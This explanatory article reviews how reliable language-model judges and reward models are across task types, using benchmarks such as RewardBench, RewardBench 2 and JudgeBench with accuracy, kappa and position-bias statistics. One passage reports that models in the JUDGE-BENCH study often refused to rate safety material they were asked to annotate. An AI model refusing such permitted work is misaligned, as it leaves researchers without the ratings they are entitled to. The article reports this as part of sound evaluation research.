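# How the reliability of language-model judges varies by type of task

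## What it means to test a judge

A judge is a language model used to grade, compare or accept another model's output. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) introduced the usual name for this practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", and proposed using strong models in place of the people who rate chatbots. Model judges are attractive mainly because they cost less than human ones. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, a human expert took 109 minutes on average to assess one piece of work, at a cost of about $86.

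Developers use judges to rank models, to supply the reward in training, and to check work as it is produced, for instance by picking the best of several candidate answers. Depending on the use, a mistaken verdict can move a model up or down a leaderboard, teach a model to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewarded, or let a bad answer reach a user.

Reward models are closely related to judges. Developers train them on preference data (records of which answer people or other models preferred) to give any answer a numerical score. Many benchmarks test both judges and reward models. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) counts a success whenever the better of two answers gets the higher score.

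A meta-evaluation is a study that scores judges by comparing their verdicts with trusted labels, which are the verdicts the researchers treat as correct. Much of the trouble in reading these studies arises because the labels can come from different sources.

### What goes in and what comes out

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) represents the input to a judge as a question, two candidate answers, a prompt template with the grading instructions, and settings that specify the judge model, the order of the answers, and how random the model's word choice is. In pairwise judging, the judge receives both answers and returns "A", "B" or, if the template allows it, a tie. In single-answer judging, it receives one answer and returns either a score, for example from 1 to 10, or a pass or fail.

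The number of comparisons in pairwise judging rises quickly as models are added. Ten models make 45 pairings per question, and fifty make 1,225. Single-answer judging avoids this rapid growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between answers, and that absolute scores probably shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

A judge does not always give the same verdict on the same input. Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for their pair. This was a stress test with answers of similar quality, and both judges are now old. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so some of the flips may reflect order rather than noise. When the judges scored each answer separately, the average scores for the two answers differed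 by less than half a point out of ten, but a judge required to pick a winner will pick one even when its own scores are that close.

### One item from start to finish

Suppose researchers collect two answers to the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" One uses the correct factorisation of 360 and reaches 24. The other uses the factorisation of 180 by mistake and reaches 18, though its steps are set out just as neatly. The answer key gives 24, so the trusted label marks the first answer as better.

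The judge now gets the question and both answers, without the key. If it picks the answer with 24, the item counts as correct. The researchers then show it the same pair in the opposite order and record a second verdict. The judge's score is the percentage it gets right over a few hundred such items. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) builds its items in much the same way, with both answers from one model so that style is less of a clue to which is correct.

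A single-answer version would show the judge only the answer with 18 and ask whether it passes or fails, and a pass would count as a false acceptance.

### Where trusted labels come from

Six sources supply nearly all the labels in this literature, and each tends to go with particular kinds of task.

| Source of the label | How researchers obtain it | Tasks that usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | They compare the final answer with a known solution | Mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions |
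| Test run | They execute the program on test cases | Coding |
| Expert grading | Specialists read the work, often with a marking scheme | Mathematical proofs, professional work |
| Constraint check | A program or a person checks each stated requirement, such as a word limit | Instruction following |
| Safety policy | Annotators apply written rules on what a model should refuse | Safety and refusals |
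| Human vote | People pick the answer they prefer | Open-ended chat |

Comparing raw scores across tasks can mislead, because the type of label changes along with the task. Suppose a judge scores 90% on mathematics and 70% on chat. It may be better at judging mathematics, or the gap may come from the labels, since an answer key is nearly always right and a chat vote reflects one person's preference at one time.

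No source of labels is perfect, either. Tests can pass a program with a bug they don't check for, and an answer key can accept a right number reached by wrong reasoning. Some labels come partly from language models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used two models to assess each answer to its factuality questions independently and kept a label only where both agreed, with spot checks by hand. A judge's score on those questions therefore partly measures how much it agrees with two other models.

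### Accuracy and the two kinds of error

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the trusted label. It means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from random guessing. Chance is 50% when the judge chooses between two answers. Malik and colleagues mostly show one good answer and three bad ones, which lowers chance to 25%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score with two answers, and nearly half of the way with four.

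Pass-or-fail judging has no such fixed floor. The floor depends on the base rate, the share of answers that are good before anyone judges them. If 90% of the answers are good, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate. Two separate error rates deal with this:

false acceptance rate = bad answers passed ÷ all bad answers

false rejection rate = good answers failed ÷ all good answers

Some papers call the rate at which a judge accepts bad answers its leniency rate, and the rate at which it rejects good answers its harshness rate. In medical testing terms, with "good" as the positive result, these are one minus specificity and one minus sensitivity.

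Accuracy alone can be badly misleading. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compared two judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge had 90% accuracy but missed 43% of the violations, while the second had 85% accuracy and missed 24%. A program that never flagged anything would have had about 92% accuracy, higher than either judge. They recommend balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of violations and the share of non-violations that a judge labels correctly. By this measure, the second judge ranks higher.

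The two error rates also distort any pass rate that a judge reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work this out with a formula equivalent to this one:

reported pass rate = base rate × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false acceptance rate

If a judge accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, it will report a pass rate of 60% for a model whose answers are good half of the time, and 84% for a model whose answers are good 90% of the time. The real gap of 40 points shrinks to 24 because the judge's errors raise the weaker model's pass rate and lower the stronger one's. Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the true pass rate from the reported one. Lee and colleagues estimate the error rates from a sample that people have labelled.

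Base rates matter just as much to someone who uses the judge as a filter. If half of all answers are good, 75% of those the same judge accepts are good, but if only one in ten is good, that share falls to 25%.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

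A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Chance agreement is the product of how often each rater uses a label, summed over all labels. Suppose a judge agrees with trusted labels on 85% of items. If both use "good" and "bad" half of the time each, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If both use "good" 90% of the time and "bad" 10%, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

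The error rates behind those numbers are worth a look. Every row below has 85% agreement.

| Base rate | Share the judge passes | False acceptance | False rejection | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% | 0.70 |
| 90% | 90% | 75% | 8% | 0.17 |
| 90% | 78% | 15% | 15% | 0.46 |

A kappa of 0.17 is a fair warning about a judge that accepts three in four bad answers. Kappa is harder to interpret in the last row, which has exactly the same error rates as the top row but a kappa of 0.46 instead of 0.70, because good answers are more common. Collot and colleagues object to kappa for this reason, and add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. The effect can be extreme in real data. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, found 84% agreement but a kappa of 0.04 when three reviewers sorted 57 clinical trials into two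 types and nearly all the trials were of one type. Kappa is most useful next to the error rates and the base rate, because alone it can mislead as much as accuracy does.

Agreement and kappa must also come from the same items. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on a set of chat comparisons. It reports that 85% agreement there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. But it puts chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa of 0.77. The figures probably differ because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa includes them. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the figures are consistent. An automated grader and human experts agree on 96.2% of items, with 57.6% expected by chance, and the reported kappa of 0.911 matches the formula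 apart from rounding.

### Position bias and the swapped order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer shown in a particular place. Norman and colleagues measure it by showing every pair in both orders and taking the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the answer shown first. Across their judges, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model for which one position won about 69% of the time. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated the test, which shows that a judge's consistent verdicts are not necessarily correct.

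A careless test layout can hide or even reward a judge's bias toward one answer position. In an early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to prompt wording, the correct answer always came first, and most judges scored a perfect 1.000 only because of this layout. The current version shows every pair in both orders, so a judge that always answers "A" gets 50%.

Researchers now commonly ask a judge to compare the same two answers twice, with the order swapped, but they score the two verdicts in different ways. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if it wins in both orders, and otherwise call a tie. Tan and colleagues count contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under this stricter rule, a judge that flips a coin independently each time scores only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, because it has to be right in both orders. A judge that always picks the answer shown first scores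 zero. A judge can score 50% by guessing only if it guesses consistently, for example by always choosing the longer answer when length is unrelated to correctness. Tan and colleagues nonetheless describe scores near 50% as no better than random guessing, which is too harsh on a judge whose failures are mostly contradictions.

### When people disagree

For 360 and its divisors, 100% is a sensible target. For a cover letter or a piece of advice it isn't, because qualified people would not reach it themselves. The yardstick there is the human agreement level: how often qualified people agree with one another on the same items. In *GDPval*, where graders compare a model's work with a professional's, the automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. That sounds poor until one learns that the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. (Both figures give half credit when one side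 called a tie and the other did not.)

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose that for every pair of answers, four people in five would prefer the same one. Two people picked at random then agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random person 80% of the time, which is the highest possible rate. A judge at 75% is therefore above the human level but below the ceiling. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on several older preference sets at only 60% to 70%, because the annotators disagreed so much.

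People agree more when the questions are narrower. On the pass-or-fail criteria in *MKA*, human raters agreed with each other 99.8% of the time. The grader agreed with people 96.2% of the time, which is less impressive than it looks because it disagreed with them about nineteen times as often as they disagreed among themselves. People agree less on numerical scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), two human graders came within ten percentage points of each other 46.7% of the time, and the judge came within ten points of a human 40% of the time. The judge was also 6.4 points more lenient on average, a consistent bias that agreement rates would not reveal.

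Noisy labels can also make a judge look better than it is. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another. Over all items, an older Claude model matched the human majority about as well as people matched each other (0.72 against 0.70 on a statistic related to kappa). On the 58% of items where people were unanimous, the model scored 0.83 and the people 1.00. On the most disputed 16%, the model scored 0.37 and the people 0.04. The model can score higher than the people on disputed items because when two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any third answer, even a coin flip, matches one of them. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the items on which people agreed separately from those on which they split.

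## Studies that compare several types of task at once

Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because the judges, prompts and scoring rules all differ. A few studies run the same judges on several types of task, which removes at least the difference in judges. But the labels and the difficulty of the items researchers happened to collect still vary from task to task.

### The first RewardBench

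Lambert and colleagues built the first RewardBench in 2024 from pairs of answers in four main categories: Chat (358 pairs), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740) and Reasoning, which covers mathematics and code (1,431). The best open reward model they tested scored 96.9% on Chat, 76.8% on Chat Hard, 92.2% on Safety and 97.3% on Reasoning.

Chat is not always easy to judge. Llama 3 70B scored 97.6% on the Chat category but only 58.9% on Chat Hard, though both test chat. Some Chat pairs set an answer from GPT-4 Turbo against one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. Most Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, a collection of comparisons designed to fool judges, in which the worse answer often looks good but responds to a slightly different request. The choice of wrong answers accounts for the gap of nearly 39 points, and few gaps between types of task are as large.

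The benchmark leaves little room for higher scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on most of the same pairs, and the model scored 95% or more on Chat and Reasoning, 88% on Safety and 80% on Chat Hard.

### What RewardBench 2 contains

The successor, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. They made it harder by including more wrong answers per prompt and using new prompts, about 70% of them from real conversations with chatbots.

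| Subset | Prompts | What the better answer does | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Agreement between two language models |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Meets an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program that checks the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right result | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check of every item |
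| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that a model should decline | Written rules applied by GPT-4o, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question the user asked | Construction: the worse answers respond to an altered question |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any one of several right answers | Manual writing and checking |

The Ties subset is scored differently from the rest. Its questions have several right answers, as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A judge does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the right answers' scores are closer to each other than to the wrong answers' scores. Later users of the benchmark often leave this subset out.

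Every item in the Safety subset has one answer that declines and three that comply, so a judge that always preferred the refusal would score close to 100%. The subset therefore can't be used to identify a judge that marks down harmless, helpful answers. The 2024 version could, because 250 of its safety pairs used innocent questions containing alarming words, where the helpful answer was the better one.

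For the Factuality subset, Malik and colleagues collected some wrong answers from models that made natural errors and others from models told to insert subtle mistakes. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. They used both kinds because natural errors alone gave them too few items, but the same judges would have scored lower on the same type of task if the subset had contained only natural errors.

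### Scores in 2025

Malik and colleagues tested each general-purpose model in two ways, by having it choose the best of the four answers and by having it rate each answer separately, and kept the better result. These are the scores, in percent, for three of these models and for the reward model with the highest average.

| Model | Precise instructions | Factuality | Mathematics | Focus | Safety |
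|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9 | 75.5 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 89.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.4 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 92.1 | 90.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 66.3 | 84.6 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 |

Judges score lowest on precise instructions in every row. Incorrect labels probably don't explain this, because a program checked each constraint. All four answers to a prompt came from the same model, so a judge could not do well just by favouring answers from a stronger model.

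Comparing two judges on one subset is safer than comparing scores across two subsets, because the items and labels stay the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 by 20 points on precise instructions and 15 on mathematics, but lost by 7 on factuality and 6 on focus. Their averages over all six subsets were three points apart, so the averages are a poor guide to which judge to use for checking facts.

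Training explains some of these differences. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model on two collections of preference data. Training on one collection gave scores of 74.3% on factuality and 71.3% on focus, while training on the other gave 62.9% and 93.7%. The starting model mattered more for mathematics, where a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained from Qwen 2.5 scored 71.6%, slightly above one ten times its size trained from Llama 3.1.

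Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 73.3% as a judge of factuality, even though Malik and colleagues had used a Claude 3.7 Sonnet model to check the labels. They had asked it which of the four answers was most accurate and thrown out every item where it disagreed with GPT-4o, so it should have agreed with nearly all the remaining labels. The score is probably low because judges on this benchmark receive general instructions about quality rather than a question about accuracy, and an answer with a small factual error can easily look better overall.

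### Scores in 2026

Two studies from 2026 give subset scores for newer judges. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had OpenAI and Anthropic models rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, with reasoning switched off. They counted an item as correct only if the right answer got the highest score outright. They also tried averaging eight ratings of each answer. Yue and colleagues instead had the judge choose among the four answers. Their results are in the last two rows of the table below.

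| Judge | Method | Precise instructions | Factuality | Mathematics | Focus | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | One rating | 34.0 | 76.4 | 61.2 | 70.1 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mean of eight | 44.7 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 81.8 | 92.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One rating | 38.1 | 71.6 | 75.3 | 72.1 | 84.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mean of eight | 52.9 | 84.7 | 89.0 | 83.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mean of eight | 64.4 | 82.5 | 90.2 | 83.0 | 94.4 |
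| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Choice among four | 45.0 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 88.6 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Choice among four | 30.0 | 52.2 | 59.0 | 74.4 | 69.6 |

Precise instructions are still the hardest subset for every judge, usually by a wide margin. The order of the other subsets has changed, and it was never very firm. Safety is the easiest subset in most of Lail and Markham's rows but the second hardest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mathematics is the second hardest for GPT-5.4 and the easiest for Sonnet 4.6 with eight ratings. Small differences mean little, because Lail and Markham put the margin of error on the two smallest subsets, mathematics and precise instructions, at roughly 6 to 8 points either way.

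The 2026 scores are often lower than the 2025 ones, but the studies scored ties differently, so the drop doesn't mean that judges got worse. With one rating per answer, GPT-5.4 produced a tie on 20.4% of items, and Lail and Markham marked every tie as wrong. Malik and colleagues would have given half a point whenever the right answer tied with one other for the top score. That rule alone could have raised GPT-5.4's overall score from 71.7% to as much as 82%.

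Ties also help to explain why averaging eight ratings works so much better than using one. Averaging cut GPT-5.4's tie rate to 4.5% and raised its accuracy to 81.5%. A judge that gives two answers of different quality the same score may still slightly favour one of them, and repeated ratings reveal this preference. The method improved accuracy on all five subsets, although GPT-5.4 stayed below 50% on precise instructions. With eight ratings, Haiku 4.5 beat both larger models overall, at about a quarter of the cost of running them the same way.

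### How much the instructions change

Lail and Markham tested whether one extra sentence telling the judge what to look for would help. For mathematics, the sentence told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. GPT-5.4's score with one rating rose from 61.2% to 73.2%, but Sonnet 4.6's score with eight ratings fell from 89.0% to 75.3%, a drop too large to put down to chance. On tasks with precise instructions, telling GPT-5.4 to check every explicit constraint made no clear difference (34.0% without the sentence and 32.1% with it), possibly because the judge still failed to check the constraints properly.

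Longer guidance had much larger effects. Yue and colleagues gave a strong model 100 labelled items from each subset and had it write reusable grading instructions, which they tested on the remaining items. The instructions explain how to compare the answers and what to prioritise, and list principles for particular cases. With these instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 68.0% to 96.4% on safety, from 45.0% to 76.1% on precise instructions and from 69.1% to 84.4% on factuality.

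The safety result is the easiest to explain. The better answer in that subset always declines, and anyone who has read 100 labelled items can write down that rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash learned which policy the labels follow, rather than becoming better at recognising danger in general. Its earlier score of 68% mostly reflected a difference between its policy and that of the labels. The gain on precise instructions is probably better evidence of ability, because the constraint is already in the prompt, but it rests on only about 60 test items.

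Guidance written without labels could lower a judge's score on some tasks. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote its own criteria for each question before judging, its safety score fell from 68.0% to 60.9%, though its score on precise instructions rose to 56.7%. Guidance for the wrong task could also be worse than none, since a judge looking for the most relevant answer will readily accept a false one. When Yue and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the instructions made for Focus and tested it on Factuality, its accuracy fell from 52% to 41%.

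Retraining a judge to improve it on one type of task can make it worse on another, so the other types should be retested. *VERA* (2026) presents a method for updating judges on new preference data. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge trained this way scored 70.2% on trick pairs for instruction following, against 57.1% for the better of two standard training methods, but its accuracy on the safety subset of RewardBench 2 fell. Replaying selected older examples during training recovered part of the loss.

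### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues ran the largest study, with 21 judges and about 541,000 verdicts. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, where people voted on chat answers, 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right, and 2,981 from the first RewardBench. The judges' agreement with the labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench and from 0.62 to 0.90 on RewardBench. The table gives kappa for six of the judges, and how often each changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

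| Judge | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Flips on MT-Bench | Flips on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
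| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 12.7% | 38.0% |

JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, according to both the original paper by Tan and colleagues and Yue and colleagues. Norman and colleagues incorrectly list its contents as mathematics, coding, creative writing and analysis. Creative writing would be an odd fit for a benchmark of objectively correct answers. MT-Bench and JudgeBench therefore differ mostly in that the first tests whether a judge matches people's preferences and the second tests whether it finds the correct answer.

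Whether MT-Bench or JudgeBench is harder depends on the judge. Excluding comparisons that people called ties, agreement with the MT-Bench voters ranged from 79% to 85% across all 21 judges. On JudgeBench, scores ranged from 65% to 96%. Seven judges, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and the other fourteen did worse. GPT-4o scored 83% on MT-Bench and 67% on JudgeBench, while Opus 4.6 scored 85% and 96%.

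Across successive OpenAI models, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, but on MT-Bench it barely changed (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). Better models are better at finding right answers, but disagreement among people limits how well any judge can predict their votes. Researchers who ranked types of task by difficulty using 2024 judges could well find the order reversed with 2026 judges.

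The ranking of judges also changes between benchmarks, with 11 of the 21 moving by at least four places. Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the abstract gives the maximum as 14). MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on every benchmark. Norman and colleagues say the same of Opus 4.6, but it is fourth on RewardBench in their table.

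These jumps in rank exaggerate the differences between judges, because their scores on MT-Bench are so close. Kappa there differs by only 0.03 between sixth and seventeenth place, and a slightly different sample of questions could reorder them. Ranks on JudgeBench are more informative. Llama 3.3 70B is only about as good as most other judges at evaluating chat, and it is much worse than they are at identifying correct answers.

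Swapping the order of the answers changed verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, with average flip rates over 17 judges of 17.3% and 9.9%. In the figures for individual judges, the rate rose by half or more for ten of the 17, although the count in the paper's text is seven of 16. It fell for four, most clearly for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were also the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench. This makes sense if position decides the verdict mainly when a judge can't tell which answer is right. Measuring flips requires no labels, so a high rate is a useful early warning on a new task, but a low rate is much weaker evidence of reliability because a judge can be wrong in both orders.

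Norman and colleagues switched reasoning off where they could, to treat the judges alike and to keep long reasoning from cutting off the verdict. The results may therefore understate what these models can do when they reason first, especially on JudgeBench. The treatment was not quite equal, because both Gemini Pro models kept a small reasoning allowance of 128 tokens (short pieces of text) and the settings list no suppression of reasoning for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B. Of these four models, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro either led on MT-Bench or ranked much higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Leftover reasoning may have helped, but four models are too few to tell.

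### Why kappa is so low on MT-Bench

On MT-Bench, agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and conclude that percentage agreement greatly overstates judges' ability. But chance agreement explains only a small part of the gap. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because they count towards kappa but not towards the agreement figure.

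With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement over all comparisons, including ties. Suppose people called a third of the comparisons ties, and a judge agreed with them on 85% of the others but only a quarter of the ties. Its overall agreement would be 0.85 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 65%. The real share of ties may differ, but the example shows that a judge can have a kappa this low even if it is good at picking winners, because it is poor at recognising ties.

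The other benchmarks support this reading, because their labels have no ties. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is one half, and kappa is twice the agreement minus one. GPT-5.4 agreed with 94.0% of the RewardBench labels, so its kappa should be 0.88, and the reported figure is 0.879. On such a benchmark, the gap between agreement and kappa equals the judge's error rate. Norman and colleagues are right that a percentage needs a baseline, but the kappas of 0.46 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on RewardBench do not show that GPT-5.4 is half as reliable on chat, because only the MT-Bench figure includes ties.

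### Twenty annotation tasks

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of tasks, including translation, summaries, dialogue, grammar, reasoning steps and toxicity. The researchers assembled JUDGE-BENCH from 20 existing datasets, with more than 70,000 items that people had already rated. They gave 11 models the original instructions for human raters, where these existed, and told the models to answer without explanation.

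The researchers used kappa for ratings in categories and Spearman's correlation for ratings on a scale. Spearman's correlation measures how similarly two raters order items, from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). GPT-4o had the best averages, with a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50. These averages are not very informative because the scores vary so much, even between datasets of the same type.

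| Type of task | Measure | GPT-4o's best dataset | GPT-4o's worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Kappa | 0.84 (ordinary pairs) | 0.58 (trick pairs) |
| Correctness of reasoning steps | Kappa | 0.59 (school mathematics) | 0.16 (everyday situations) |
| Toxicity and safety | Kappa | 0.49 (toxic chat messages) | −0.24 (safety of conversations) |
| Quality of summaries | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.35 |
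| Quality of translations | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.17 |

A judge's reliability often varies as much within a type of task as between types. In translation, GPT-4o's correlation with human raters was 0.63 on English-to-German texts from a 2020 competition and 0.22 on those from 2023. Reliability can also vary widely within a single dataset. Across 63 points of grammar in the same collection of sentences, GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.22. A judge's good performance on translation or grammar is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another dataset of the same type.

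Disagreement between people explains only part of the variation. For items rated by several people, Bavaresco and colleagues estimated an upper limit for models from how well a single person matched the combined ratings. GPT-4o came close to this limit on one set of summaries checked for factual consistency (0.72 against 0.74), but on the Topical Chat dialogue dataset its kappa was 0.05, compared with 0.58 for people.

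Models often refused to rate safety material or gave an explanation instead, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced each invalid reply with a random rating. This pushes scores towards zero and may explain some of the near-zero kappas on medical safety. It can't explain the kappa of −0.24, because random ratings don't produce consistent disagreement. All six models with nearly complete replies had negative scores on that dataset, so they seem to have applied a similar standard of safety that differed from the raters'. The raters didn't agree much with each other either (their upper limit was 0.27).

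The judges in this study are now old and few people would still use them, but its findings about the data may last longer. On scaled ratings, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Every model also matched human ratings better on text written by people than on text written by machines, which is a drawback because people use language-model judges mainly to grade machine-written text.

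## Knowledge, reasoning and mathematics with an answer key

When labels come from an answer key, a low score for a judge is more likely to reflect the judge's errors than errors in the labels. JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues, is the main test of this kind and is a different collection from JUDGE-BENCH.

### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

Tan and colleagues start with existing questions that have known answers. The knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each. The reasoning and mathematics questions come from LiveBench, which includes logic puzzles and competition problems. A smaller set of coding questions comes from programming contests.

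1. GPT-4o answers each question several times. For the knowledge category it wrote 7,000 answers to 1,400 questions, or five each.
2. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with the key.
3. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checks the same answer against the key, ignoring format. If the program and the model disagree, the researchers throw the answer out.
4. They drop every question that GPT-4o got right each time or wrong each time. Only 347 of the 1,400 knowledge questions had answers of both kinds.
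5. They pair a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question.

The third step removes answers that fail only on format. For example, GPT-4o was asked which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right, and was told to write the letter of its choice five times. It chose the correct option but wrote "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII", so the program marked the answer wrong. In a pair built from that answer, a judge could have picked the answer marked correct by spotting the typo.

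The fourth step makes the benchmark hard. Tan and colleagues reason that if a model gets a question right only some of the time, it will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Length doesn't help a judge tell them apart either, because the right and wrong answers average almost the same number of tokens (562 and 561).

The finished set has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge (11 per subject), 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. A judge gets a pair right if it picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it in one order and calls a tie in the other. Two ties count as wrong.

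These samples are small, so a single mathematics pair changes a judge's score by 1.8 percentage points. When Tan and colleagues enlarged the knowledge category to 770 pairs, the scores of six judges moved by up to 4.3 points, but their ranking stayed the same.

### Scores in 2024 and early 2025

All the judges below used the same prompt, with an instruction to write their own answer before comparing the two candidate answers. The overall score includes the coding pairs.

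| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 73.1 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.9 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 80.9 |

The bottom four are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. Writing an answer first also helped GPT-4o. When prompted only for a verdict, it scored 50.9% overall and 66.1% on mathematics.

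Most of the small models trained specifically as judges did badly, often because they failed to pick a clear winner. PandaLM scored 13.1% and called a tie in 479 of 700 verdicts. JudgeLM-7B gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of the pairs when the order of the answers changed.

Reward models scored between 59% and 64%, and Tan and colleagues describe them as on a par with much more powerful language models. But the scoring rule favors reward models. A reward model scores each answer once, so it can't contradict itself, and it would get 50% by scoring at random, whereas a language-model judge would get 25% by guessing. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.3%, compared with 40.9% for the Llama model it was built from, but some of that gap comes from the scoring rule.

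### Why knowledge gained least from reasoning

From GPT-4o to o3-mini at high effort, accuracy rose least in mathematics (12.5 points, against 16.9 in knowledge), but mathematics had started at 75% and had less room to rise. Measured by the share of errors removed, knowledge improved least, with errors falling by about a third, compared with half in mathematics and nearly four fifths in reasoning.

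GPT-4o and o3-mini differ in more than reasoning, so comparing o3-mini at low and high effort isolates the effect of reasoning better. High effort raised its accuracy by 20 points on reasoning pairs, 4.5 on knowledge pairs and 3.6 on mathematics pairs, though the mathematics gain amounts to only two pairs. It removed two thirds of the errors o3-mini made at low effort on reasoning pairs, but only an eighth of those on knowledge pairs.

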